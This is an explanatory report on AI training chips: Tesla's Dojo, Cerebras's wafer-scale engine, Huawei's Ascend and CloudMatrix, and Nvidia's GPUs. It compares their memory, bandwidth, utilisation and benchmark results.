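Dojo was late. Patel and Kostovic report that Tesla meant to increase production several times in 2022 but failed because of problems with the chip and the system. Production began in mid-2023. Tesla then had about 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, with a combined BF16 peak of 5 exaFLOPS, so it needed nearly five ExaPODs to match them. In an article on the departure of Dojo's head, Ganesh Venkataramanan, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk planned to spend more than $1 billion on the project by the end of 2024. Musk called Dojo a "long shot" in January 2024.

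Tesla cancelled the second version, Dojo 2, only about a month after it entered production, according to xpu.pub. Bloomberg Law reported the shutdown in August 2025 in *Tesla Disbands Dojo Supercomputer Team, Unwinding Key AI Effort*. People familiar with the matter said that Musk had ordered it and that Peter Bannon, who led Dojo, was leaving. About 20 members of the team had recently gone to a new company, DensityAI, and Tesla was moving the rest to other computing projects.

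Musk explained on X that it made no sense to divide Tesla's resources between Dojo and the quite different AI5 and AI6 line of chips for cars and robots. He expected the AI5 and AI6 chips to be excellent for inference and "at least pretty good for training". He also called Dojo 2 an "evolutionary dead end", a remark that TechNews recalled when the project resumed.

On 18 January 2026, five months after Tesla shut Dojo down, Musk wrote that the AI5 design was "in good shape" and that Tesla would restart work on Dojo 3 (Whitley, 2026, *Musk says Tesla will restart work on chip project Dojo3*). In another post that day, quoted in TechSpot's *Tesla restarts Dojo AI project after shutdown*, he said that Dojo 3 would have a new purpose, "space-based AI compute".

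Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reported in November 2026 that Dojo 3 will also drop the SRAM-centred architecture and use several chiplets with stacked HBM. This is close to the usual design for a training chip. Dojo 3 is still a plan in late 2026, since Tesla has given no performance, memory size, manufacturing process or date for it, as ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) points out.

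AI5 is closer, and Tesla expects volume production in the second quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Musk said in November that the first chips would go to Tesla's humanoid robots and its training clusters (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*). AI5 may be a modest training chip, since 快科技's *特斯拉SI系列芯片蓝图流出* (2026) estimates that it will have 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 GB per second, at most about a fifth of Ironwood's.

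### What is known about the causes

Tesla lost many of Dojo's engineers, and Abdullahi (2025) reports in *Tesla Ends Dojo Supercomputer Project, Focuses on Next-Gen AI Chips* that they left before the shutdown. It is less clear how much the departures contributed to the decision, since engineers also leave projects they expect to end. Musk gave the expense of developing two chip lines at once as a reason, but he didn't say how much Tesla had spent or would save.

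Musk predicted that AI5 and AI6 would be good enough for training when AI5 was still almost two years from volume production. The Decoder reported that most of Tesla's computing power would come from Nvidia and AMD in the meantime. Tesla was therefore replacing Dojo with GPUs first and with AI5 and AI6 later, if they worked well enough.

Tesla may have given up because the D1 had too little memory, which is a reasonable conjecture. According to *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, TechInsights warned early on that the lack of an external memory interface would cause trouble, and Dojo 3's HBM suggests that Tesla's designers now agree. But Tesla could have changed the design for other reasons, and at its 2022 AI Day it presented measurements in which a Dojo chip matched or beat Nvidia's A100 on two of Tesla's own networks. The shortage of memory would matter more for larger models. Another explanation,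 from xpu.pub, also fits the delays: Tesla attempted too many new things at once and aimed Dojo at robots and other AI as well as driving.

### Cerebras's single-wafer chip

Cerebras, a Californian company, went further than Tesla in joining chips together. Chipmakers normally print the same pattern many times on a round silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, then cut the wafer into separate chips. Cerebras keeps the largest possible square in one piece, 21.5 centimetres on each side, and adds wires across the strips where the saw would have cut. The result is the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE).

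The third version, WSE-3, came out in 2024. Cerebras says it has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM, or about 48 KB per core, and that the cores can together read 21 petabytes per second from that SRAM. Ironwood's HBM delivers 7.3 terabytes per second. Cerebras advertises a peak of 125 petaFLOPS in FP16, but this assumes that the cores skip many multiplications by zero. For WSE-2, the company gave a peak of 62.5 petaFLOPS with skipping and 7.5 without. At the same ratio, WSE-3 would have a peak of about 15 petaFLOPS on ordinary dense matrices, between six and seven times Ironwood's in BF16.

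Cerebras designs the WSE to work despite manufacturing flaws, because a chip this large will almost certainly have some. If a process leaves an average of one flaw per 1,000 square millimetres, a WSE, which covers 46,225 square millimetres, would have about 46, and the chance of a perfect one would be around 1 in 10^20. Each core takes up about 0.05 square millimetres, so a flaw usually ruins just one of the 900,000 cores. The wafer has spare cores and spare links between them. After testing, Cerebras sets the links to go around the bad cores, so software can treat the wafer as a complete rectangular grid.

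Tesla could avoid much of this problem because it tested each D1 separately and put only good ones on a tile. It then had to connect the chips through the packaging, whereas Cerebras uses ordinary on-chip wiring.

### Weight streaming

A WSE-3 has four times the SRAM of a Dojo tile, but 44 GB is still very little for training. At 16 bytes per parameter, it can hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state of 2.75 billion parameters, with no room left for activations. A trillion parameters would take 16 terabytes, or 364 wafers. The weights alone, at 2 bytes each, would take 46 wafers.

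Cerebras's answer, which it introduced in 2021, is to keep the weights somewhere else. They sit with the optimiser state in a separate memory system called MemoryX, which uses ordinary memory chips and can grow to many terabytes. The wafer holds the activations. A training step then works like this:

1. MemoryX sends the first layer's weights to the wafer.
2. As each weight arrives, the cores multiply it by the activations they hold and add up the results. They don't need to keep the weight afterwards.
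3. The next layer's weights follow, until the batch has passed through the whole model.
4. For the backward pass, MemoryX sends the weights again in reverse order. The wafer calculates each layer's gradients and sends them out.
5. MemoryX updates the weights.

To use several wafers, Cerebras connects them to MemoryX through a network called SwarmX. SwarmX copies the outgoing weights to every wafer and sums the gradients on their way back. This is data parallelism, but no wafer has to store the model. Developers can skip tensor and pipeline parallelism, and the same program can train a model of one billion or a hundred billion parameters.

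The weak point of a Cerebras system is its external connection, which provides 1.2 terabits per second of Ethernet, or 150 GB per second. Sending the 140 GB of weights of a 70-billion-parameter model over this connection takes almost a second, and each training step requires two such transfers. The same test that gave about 2,000 tokens for Dojo gives 100,000 for WSE-3.

| | Dojo tile | WSE-3 | Ironwood chip |
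|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM (GB) | 11 | 44 | about 0.13 |
| Dense 16-bit peak (petaFLOPS) | 9 | about 15 | 2.3 |
| Larger memory | HBM on cards at the tray's edge | MemoryX, in separate cabinets | HBM in the same package |
| Bandwidth to that memory (TB/s) | 4.5 through one edge | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Tokens needed per load of the weights, 16-bit | about 2,000 | about 100,000 | about 316 |

A large batch can supply 100,000 tokens to each of a few wafers, but not to each of thousands. Meta trained Llama 3 405B with batches of up to 16 million tokens. At 100,000 tokens per wafer, a 16-million-token batch occupies 160 wafers. Their combined dense peak in BF16 is 2.4 exaFLOPS, a ninth of an Ironwood pod's. Cerebras says that up to 2,048 systems can work together. If the same batch were split among that many, each would get about 7,800 tokens and, on this estimate, would spend little more than a tenth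 of its time on useful arithmetic. Weights with many zeros, or with fewer bits, would reduce the traffic and raise that share.

Memory for activations is a further constraint. For Llama 3 70B, storing only each layer's 8,192 input numbers takes 1.3 MB per token across 80 layers, so 100,000 tokens need 131 GB, three times the wafer's memory. The software must either send activations off the wafer over the same links as the weights, or process the tokens in smaller portions and fetch the weights again for each portion.

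Both companies therefore made data much faster to reach in SRAM than outside it. This suits a model whose working data fit in the SRAM, but frontier language models outgrew it by a factor of hundreds. SRAM capacity has grown slowly, from 40 GB on the WSE-2 to 44 GB on the WSE-3, while the number of transistors rose by about half.

### Models trained on the wafer

In 2023 Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, seven language models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters that it had trained on 16 of its CS-2 systems, each with one WSE-2. It trained the largest on about 257 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took 2 × 10^22 FLOP, around 300 times less than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed.

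G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, then paid for larger clusters called Condor Galaxy. Its partners used them for Jais, a family of Arabic and English models that began with 13 and 30 billion parameters in 2023 and later reached 70 billion. Even if a model of that size were trained on as many tokens as Llama 3, it would need only a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example of a frontier run.

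Cerebras also announced in 2024 that it and Sandia National Laboratories had trained a trillion-parameter model on a single CS-3. This demonstrated that such a model fits and runs on one system, which is an advantage of weight streaming, but one wafer at 40% utilisation would need over 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. No leading developer has publicly reported pre-training a frontier model on Cerebras hardware.

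### The turn to inference

Cerebras abandoned weight streaming for the inference service it opened in August 2024. Decoding requires all the active weights for every token, so a 70-billion-parameter model that streamed them at 150 GB per second would produce about one token per second for each user. Cerebras instead keeps the weights in SRAM. Four wafers can hold the model's 140 GB, with some layers on each. Only activations pass between wafers. For one token of Llama 3 70B these are 16 KB, which the same external link carries in about a tenth of a microsecond, so the link's bandwidth, which limits training, hardly affects inference.

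SRAM also supplies the bandwidth that decode lacks on other chips. A WSE-3 can read all its SRAM in about two microseconds, while Ironwood takes about 28 milliseconds to read its entire HBM.

At launch, Cerebras reported 450 tokens per second for each user of Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit weights. Two months later, after changes to its software, it reported 2,100. At the launch speed, each token took 2.2 milliseconds, far longer than reading the weights takes. Most of that time went to other work, such as passing results between cores in one layer after another, so memory was no longer the bottleneck.

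The wafer's small memory still makes its speed expensive. A trillion-parameter model with 8-bit weights needs 23 wafers just to hold the weights. The 42.9 GB cache that Patel and Singh calculated for one long conversation with Llama 3 70B would nearly fill another. Newer models have more compact caches, and users of coding agents will pay extra for quick answers, so the service has a market despite its cost.

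### Software, buyers and volume

Tesla wrote Dojo's software for its own teams. The D1 has its own instruction set, partly borrowed from the open RISC-V standard, and its compiler must account for the layout of the whole system. Supporting a few image networks on it was manageable. Cerebras sells to outsiders, so it must accept models written in PyTorch, but with weight streaming its customers avoid most of the work of dividing a model among chips.

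The difference in buyers probably mattered more to the two projects' survival. Dojo's only customer was Tesla, which could and did buy GPUs instead. Few Dojo machines were deployed, according to xpu.pub. Cerebras also depended on one customer for a time, when G42 provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024, but inference brought in other customers. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity for fast responses, in a deal worth more than $10 billion. A Microsoft deal followed in November (Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

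Cerebras's revenue has shifted from hardware towards cloud and other services. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $210.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year earlier. Cloud and other services rose 265% to $141.9 million, from about 29% of the total to 67%, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. These categories don't separate training from inference, and a customer can buy a machine for either. The company made a loss, and share warrants given to customers reduced its reported revenue by $36.4 million.

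## Huawei's Ascend: training without the newest factories

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, can't use the newest chip factories or buy the best HBM. Unlike Tesla and Cerebras, which chose to do without HBM beside the processor, it wants plenty of it. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend training chip, the 910, in 2019 on a 7-nanometre process. US restrictions then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and the Chinese foundry SMIC now makes the 910C on a process of the same class. In his 2025 speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

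US export controls restrict finished chips, memory and manufacturing tools. Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs directly, although smugglers bring in modest numbers, and Chinese chipmakers can't get the latest HBM from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* adds that the controls block ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Washington loosened the chip rules slightly in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's older H200 case by case. The controls on all three were still in force in mid-September 2026, and there has been no sign since then that Washington has lifted them. Huawei gains customers from the limits on Nvidia's chips, but its own chips are held back by the limits on memory and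 tools.

### Inside the 910C

An Ascend core has a matrix unit called the cube, two vector units, and a scalar unit that coordinates them. The cube multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices in each operation, which takes 4,096 multiplications. It uses each number 16 times, compared with 128 times in a TPU v2 grid.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes each vector unit as having a buffer of a few hundred kilobytes and two transfer engines, one that copies data in from HBM and one that writes results back. As on a TPU, the program issues these transfers itself. The engines can also access other chips' memory, so much of Huawei's communication software runs on the vector units, which leaves them less time for normalisation and their other work.

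The 910C joins two dies in one package. According to *StrataCL* (2026), each die has 24 cores and 64 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. The connection between the dies carries 540 GB per second, about a third of the memory bandwidth, so software often treats each die as a separate device.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the 910C's peak as up to 800 trillion FLOPS in FP16, about four fifths of an H100's. By the roofline rule, the 910C needs to process about 250 tokens each time it loads the weights, slightly fewer than the H100, so its memory is not especially slow relative to its arithmetic. The chip also supports 8-bit integers but not FP8, so training on it normally uses 16-bit formats.

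### One die, two chips

For the next generation, Huawei designed a single 950 die and paired it with two kinds of in-house HBM. The 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory and is for prefill and recommendation systems, while the 950DT uses faster memory and is for decode and training.

Google and Amazon instead moved decode off their training chips, to the TPU 8i and Trainium3SR respectively. Xu said Huawei put training and decode together because both need high memory and interconnect bandwidth. But the 950PR has the same interconnect bandwidth as the 950DT, and by the roofline rule the 950PR would need only about 310 tokens per load in FP8, which pre-training easily supplies. The 950DT's faster memory would help training mainly during optimiser updates and when generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

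| | 950PR | 950DT | 960 | 970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak (petaFLOPS) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| FP4 peak (petaFLOPS) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| HBM (GB) | 128 | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,600 | 4,000 | 9,600 | 14,400 |
| Date announced in 2025 | early 2026 | late 2026 | late 2027 | late 2028 |
| Position in late 2026 | on sale since March | first cluster working | moved forward to 2027's first and third quarters | still due in 2028 |

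The specifications are Huawei's targets from September 2025, as Forrester lists them. The first 950PR card fell short of them, with a peak of 804 trillion FLOPS in FP8 and 112 GB of memory.

Huawei also lists the 950DT at only 547 trillion FLOPS in BF16, about 30% less than the 910C, so the new chip is faster for training only if a developer can use eight bits or fewer. Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of up to 8,192 950DTs, would train 17 times as fast as the previous system, which has 384 910Cs. The new system has 21 times as many chips, so each would do about 20% less training work than a 910C. Xu didn't name the model or the number format used for this comparison.

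He also predicted that this system would remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for years, citing comparisons with Nvidia's racks. But Google's Ironwood pod, announced five months earlier, has an FP8 peak more than five times the Atlas 950's 8 exaFLOPS.

### How far Huawei has kept to the roadmap

Huawei has mostly kept to its dates for chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gave 30 September as the cloud service's launch date in China and 30 November for other countries. The first 950DT cluster began work in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and is for foreign customers. There is less evidence that anyone is using a full Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips, which was due in the same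 quarter.

The 960 is now ahead of its original schedule. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that a 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR in the third. However, Huawei has cut the largest 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. At 2 petaFLOPS per chip, the smaller system would provide about 8 exaFLOPS in FP8, no more than was planned for the Atlas 950. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) cites experts who blame limited production capacity and a shortage of HBM. Huawei can still connect many of these systems into a larger cluster, but over slower links.

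### CloudMatrix 384: more chips and more light

A 910C does about a third as much BF16 arithmetic as one GPU in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack from the same period. Huawei makes up for this by connecting 384 of its chips into one scale-up domain, CloudMatrix 384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with 12 racks of computing equipment and four containing only switches.

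Each of the 48 nodes has eight Ascend chips, four CPUs and seven first-level switch chips. Each first-level switch has one link to each of 16 second-level switches, which have 48 ports, one for each node. A message between nodes therefore passes through three switches, and the second level has enough capacity for every node to send at full speed. Zuo and colleagues say that bandwidth between nodes is within 3% of bandwidth inside a node, with less than a microsecond of extra delay. The network uses 448 switch chips to connect 384 Ascend chips.

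High-bandwidth copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, according to Xu, so a system of 16 racks needs optical fibre. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 14 optical transceivers per chip, or nearly 5,400 in total. Each transceiver uses power to convert electrical signals to light and back.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts the peak in BF16 at about 300 petaFLOPS for CloudMatrix and 180 for the Nvidia rack, with CloudMatrix drawing about four times the power:

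compute: 300 ÷ 180 ≈ 1.67 times

power per unit of compute: 4 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 2.4 times

Tom's Hardware gives 2.3, and Patel and colleagues give 2.6. These figures compare peak performance, so the gap in a real training run also depends on utilisation.

The extra electricity costs little compared with the hardware. If the Nvidia rack draws 145 kilowatts and both systems reach 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 56 gigawatt-hours on Nvidia's racks and 134 on CloudMatrix, excluding cooling. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $5.5 million. Finishing the run in 136 days would take 71 CloudMatrix systems, which would cost well over half a billion dollars at the reported price of about $8 million each. Supplying the power is a larger difficulty, because CloudMatrix would need 41 megawatts and Nvidia's racks 17, but a developer with spare grid capacity can accept the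 higher demand.

The network also turned out to suit mixture-of-experts models, although Huawei had designed it for fast communication in general. These models need fast links between all the chips for their all-to-all traffic. Huawei began research on UnifiedBus, the protocol behind the network, in 2019. Zuo and colleagues say that CloudMatrix was first designed before mixture-of-experts models were widespread, because such a system takes several years to design and deploy.

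### Training Pangu on Ascend

Huawei's best-documented training runs used ordinary clusters with eight processors per node, not CloudMatrix. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei's Pangu team trained a dense model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend processors with 64 GB of memory each. By the usual formula, this took 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. If each processor was as fast as one die of a 910C, the run would have taken about 75 days at the final utilisation, not counting time lost to failures.

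Pipeline parallelism was the first problem. With p stages and n portions of the batch, the share of time that chips stand idle is:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

The team divided a batch of 2,048 sequences among 128 copies of the model, so each eight-stage pipeline had 16 portions and an idle share of about 30% (7 ÷ 23). It then gave each chip six small groups of layers instead of one large group, which filled the pipeline about six times as fast and cut the idle share to 6.8%. With careful balancing of the stages, utilisation reached 43%.

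Further changes to the software raised it to 52%. The most important merged separate operations into single kernels. One such kernel splits a matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results into small pieces, so that the chip can send one piece while it calculates the next. Another handles attention without building a full table of which tokens may attend to which. (The paper calls the rise from 43% to 52% a 9% relative improvement, but it is nine percentage points, or about 21%.)

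The second model, in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion for each token. To fit the model to the chip, the team simulated about 10,000 configurations on the 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and chose one with 61 layers and 256 experts. The dimensions of the large matrices are multiples of 256, so they still divide evenly into 16 × 16 pieces after the software splits them among chips. In the simulation, this model trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers.

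Utilisation started at 18.9%, and the team reports how much each group of changes added on about 6,000 processors:

| Change | Utilisation after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Recomputing selected activations and moving others to the host's memory | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 24.3% |
| Stopping the processors from waiting for the host CPUs | 28.2% |
| Merging more operations into single kernels | 30.0% |

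The host CPUs, which send the processors their instructions, had caused especially large delays. The team reduced the number of points where everything had to wait, tied programs to particular CPU cores and sent instructions further in advance. It sent tokens to the experts in two steps, first gathering them across nodes and then distributing them inside each node, where the links are faster. It also moved experts between processors according to their predicted load.

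The finished system processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, training on as many tokens as Pangu Ultra would take about 105 days. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that later versions of the same software raised utilisation by a relative 35% on a smaller model.

These results compare well with other hardware. Google's tests on TPU v4 reached 44 to 56% utilisation, and Nvidia's engineers reached 32% with a mixture-of-experts model on the H100. But Huawei's utilisation is a share of a lower peak, and Huawei's own staff achieved it. Zuo and colleagues describe moving existing work to CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, as "almost friction-free". The list of changes Pangu needed suggests that this is true of getting a program to run, but that making it run fast takes more work.

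### DeepSeek and other developers

DeepSeek's experience supports that reading. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to train its next model on Ascend. According to the report, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems and could not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. The account relies on unnamed sources and doesn't distinguish chip faults from software or network faults.

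The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips but used more domestic chips to run them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

The evidence for post-training is firmer. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used 1,000 910C chips and adjusted all of the model's parameters. This is plausible as far as memory is concerned, since the model needs 25.6 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter and 1,000 chips have 128 terabytes. But the team started from weights that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, and pre-training takes longer and leaves less room for error.

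### What the chips hold back

Pangu Ultra shows that a developer can train a large model on chips from an older manufacturing process if it has thousands of them and engineers who know the hardware well. Its training run used about a ninth of the 10^26 FLOP in earlier examples, so it isn't evidence that the same approach works at the frontier.

Huawei seems to be limited more by chip supply than by chip speed. It plans to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in all, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Even if every die performed as well as half a 910C, their combined peak would be about 625 exaFLOPS in BF16, compared with 670 for the million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic was using by April 2026. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components.

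Analysts disagree about whether better systems can make up the difference. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley, quoted in The Straits Times, sees packaging, optical networks and the joint design of hardware and software narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's roadmap won't close the performance gap, and that more domestic memory won't be enough to close the gap in volume. It puts the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding, Huawei's technique for stacking circuits, in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship stacked logic on a far more advanced process. Chan's argument is strongest for a single system, but it is a weaker answer to Epoch AI's point about volume because CloudMatrix gets its performance by using more chips.

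The case can't show how well Chinese AI would do without Nvidia. Pangu Ultra MoE uses a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek developed while working on Nvidia GPUs, so even Huawei's own model benefited indirectly from them. The gap between Chinese and American models can't be used to measure the effect of weaker chips either, because the leading Chinese developers did much of their training on Nvidia hardware and also differ from American ones in funding, data and staff.

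A better test would be a frontier model whose developer ran both the experiments and the pre-training on Ascend. DeepSeek's planned cluster would be large enough for the final run. At 30% utilisation in BF16, 160,000 950DTs could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 44 days.

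## Nvidia's GPUs as the comparison

OpenAI, Meta and xAI trained their best-known models on Nvidia's GPUs, and DeepSeek went back to GPUs after its trouble with Ascend. If a chip designed for training had a very large advantage, these developers would probably have moved to one by now. They haven't, partly because the GPU has become close to a training chip, although it can still run almost any program.

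### How the GPU took up the features of a training chip

Nvidia first built GPUs to calculate the colours of millions of pixels at once. In 2007 it released CUDA, which lets programmers use the same hardware for other calculations. In 2012, researchers in Toronto used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than its rivals. Nvidia then began adding hardware to its GPUs for training such networks.

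| GPU and year of announcement | New features for training |
|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | HBM, and direct links between GPUs called NVLink |
| V100 (2017) | Matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, working in FP16 |
| A100 (2020) | BF16 |
| H100 (2022) | FP8, and an engine that copies blocks of data in the background |
| GB200 (2024) | FP4, and 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain |

Google never had a long lead in matrix arithmetic. Nvidia announced the V100 in May 2017, the month TPU v2 entered service. The V100's peak of about 125 trillion FLOPS in FP16 was 2.7 times TPU v2's peak in BF16.

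The GPU's matrix units have also become more like the TPU's. Each unit in a V100 multiplies only 4 × 4 blocks of numbers. In Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, a single instruction can multiply a block with 128 rows by a block with 256 columns, so the hardware uses each number it reads in more calculations.

The rest of the chip is still quite different from a TPU. An H100 has 132 small processors, each with four matrix units, 128 ordinary arithmetic units, 256 KB of SRAM and another 256 KB of registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units. The chip also has a 50 MB cache. Programmers write code for threads, which are sequences of instructions that each handle a small part of the data. Each processor can hold 2,048 threads, or about 270,000 for the whole chip, and runs them in groups of 32. When one group is waiting for data, the processor switches to another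 in the next cycle. This lets a GPU keep working through many delays that nobody predicted, whereas a TPU's compiler has to plan around delays before the program starts.

A matrix multiplication on an H100 runs roughly as follows:

1. One group of threads tells the copy engine to fetch a tile of each matrix into a processor's SRAM.
2. Other groups start the matrix units, which multiply in BF16 and add in FP32.
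3. The sums stay in the registers while the next tiles arrive.
4. The threads apply whatever operation follows, such as a normalisation, and write the results to memory.

Apart from the threads, this is close to the way a TPU does it.

### What flexibility costs

A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its inputs. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, put this overhead at about 30 picojoules in a talk at Hot Chips in 2023, using figures for an old manufacturing process. One multiplication and addition in FP16 takes about 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. The arithmetic in one matrix instruction takes about 110 picojoules, which reduces the overhead to roughly a quarter of the arithmetic energy. Jouppi's estimate that a systolic array cuts overhead more than tenfold compared it with a CPU, and a GPU with matrix units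 gets most of that saving too.

The chip area taken up by general-purpose features is harder to estimate, because Nvidia doesn't publish a full breakdown of its chips. An H100's registers total 33 MB, a quarter of the size of Ironwood's main on-chip memory, and a large part of that register space is there to hold the state of waiting threads. Data-centre GPUs have also included 64-bit arithmetic units, which are useful for scientific simulations but not for training language models. Nvidia cut these units back in the GB300, reducing 64-bit speed from roughly 40 trillion FLOPS per GPU to little more than 1 trillion, while raising FP4 speed. Its GPUs are becoming less general because its customers now mostly want them for AI.

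Comparing whole systems gives a rough upper limit on the efficiency penalty for GPUs' flexibility. Google has said that an Ironwood pod draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 2.1 trillion FLOPS per watt in BF16. A GB200 rack, with a peak of 180 petaFLOPS and a draw of 145 kilowatts, delivers about 1.2 trillion. Flexibility probably explains only part of this 1.7-fold gap, because Ironwood is the newer design and the two companies may count power differently.

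### What flexibility buys

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, shows the benefit. Standard attention code wrote a large table of scores to HBM and read it back. Dao's team reorganised the calculation so that the table never left the chip, which made training GPT-2 up to three times as fast. They did this in CUDA on GPUs already on the market, without needing any changes from Nvidia. Pallas, Google's tool for writing low-level TPU programs, came later.

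Nvidia's engineers did similar work for mixture-of-experts models. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026), they sped up DeepSeek-V3 on Blackwell by merging kernels, running attention in an 8-bit format, improving the router and overlapping the all-to-all traffic with arithmetic. None of this needed a new chip. Huawei's Pangu team made much the same kinds of changes on Ascend, so specialised chips can be adapted too. The difference is that fewer people know how to program them.

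A GPU's adaptability matters less when a new model still consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. Transformers appeared just after TPU v2, and the TPU's basic design has lasted through every large change in them since. A GPU would have a greater advantage if developers moved to a model with a lot of irregular work that doesn't fit a matrix unit, but most of the GPU's peak performance would then go unused too.

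### Racks of 72

Nvidia's counterpart to the TPU pod is the NVL72 rack, which IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* describes as containing 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* explains that NVLink switches connect all 72 GPUs. Any GPU can reach any other through a single switch, which suits the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models. Blackwell's links carry 900 GB per second in each direction, 50% more than Ironwood's. Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, doubles that to 1,800 GB per second.

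An Ironwood pod has 128 times as many chips in its domain as a GB300 rack, so Nvidia's customers must send more of their traffic over a slower network. On a GB300, that network provides about 100 GB per second per GPU, a ninth of NVLink's bandwidth. By the roofline rule, a rack with its own copy of a dense model must process about 25,000 tokens per step in BF16, or gradient exchange will take longer than the arithmetic. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has nearly 1,400 racks, so it would need a batch of about 35 million tokens.

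Amazon's Trainium2 has the same problem, but worse. Its UltraServer needs about 27,000 tokens per step but does less than a quarter as much arithmetic as a GB300 rack, so for the same total compute the batch must be more than four times as large. A GB300 rack also has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, as much as the largest Trainium3 UltraServer, which has twice as many chips.

### MLPerf Training v6.1

Peak figures can't show which machine trains faster. The nearest thing to a common test is MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons. It measures how fast a system trains a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. In its closed division, all entrants must train the same model by essentially the same method, but they can choose the number format as long as the model reaches the target. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) records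 that AMD, which also makes GPUs, used a 4-bit format in the June 2026 round. A result therefore measures the chip, the software and the choice of format together.

MLCommons published v6.1 on 16 November 2026. It has seven tasks, and Nvidia entered Vera Rubin in all of them. Nvidia (2026) compares the new GPU with the GB300:

| Task | Kind of training | GPUs of each type | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
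| DeepSeek-V3 671B | Pre-training, mixture of experts | 1,024 | 2 times |
| gpt-oss 20B | Pre-training, mixture of experts | 64 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pre-training, dense | 72 | 1.6 times |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 72 | 1.5 times |
| FLUX.1 | Image generation | 72 | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3.5 397B GRPO | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks | 64 | 1.4 times |
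| DLRMv4 | Recommendations | 128 | 1.4 times |

(The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 leave out an extra module that the total of 685 billion includes.)

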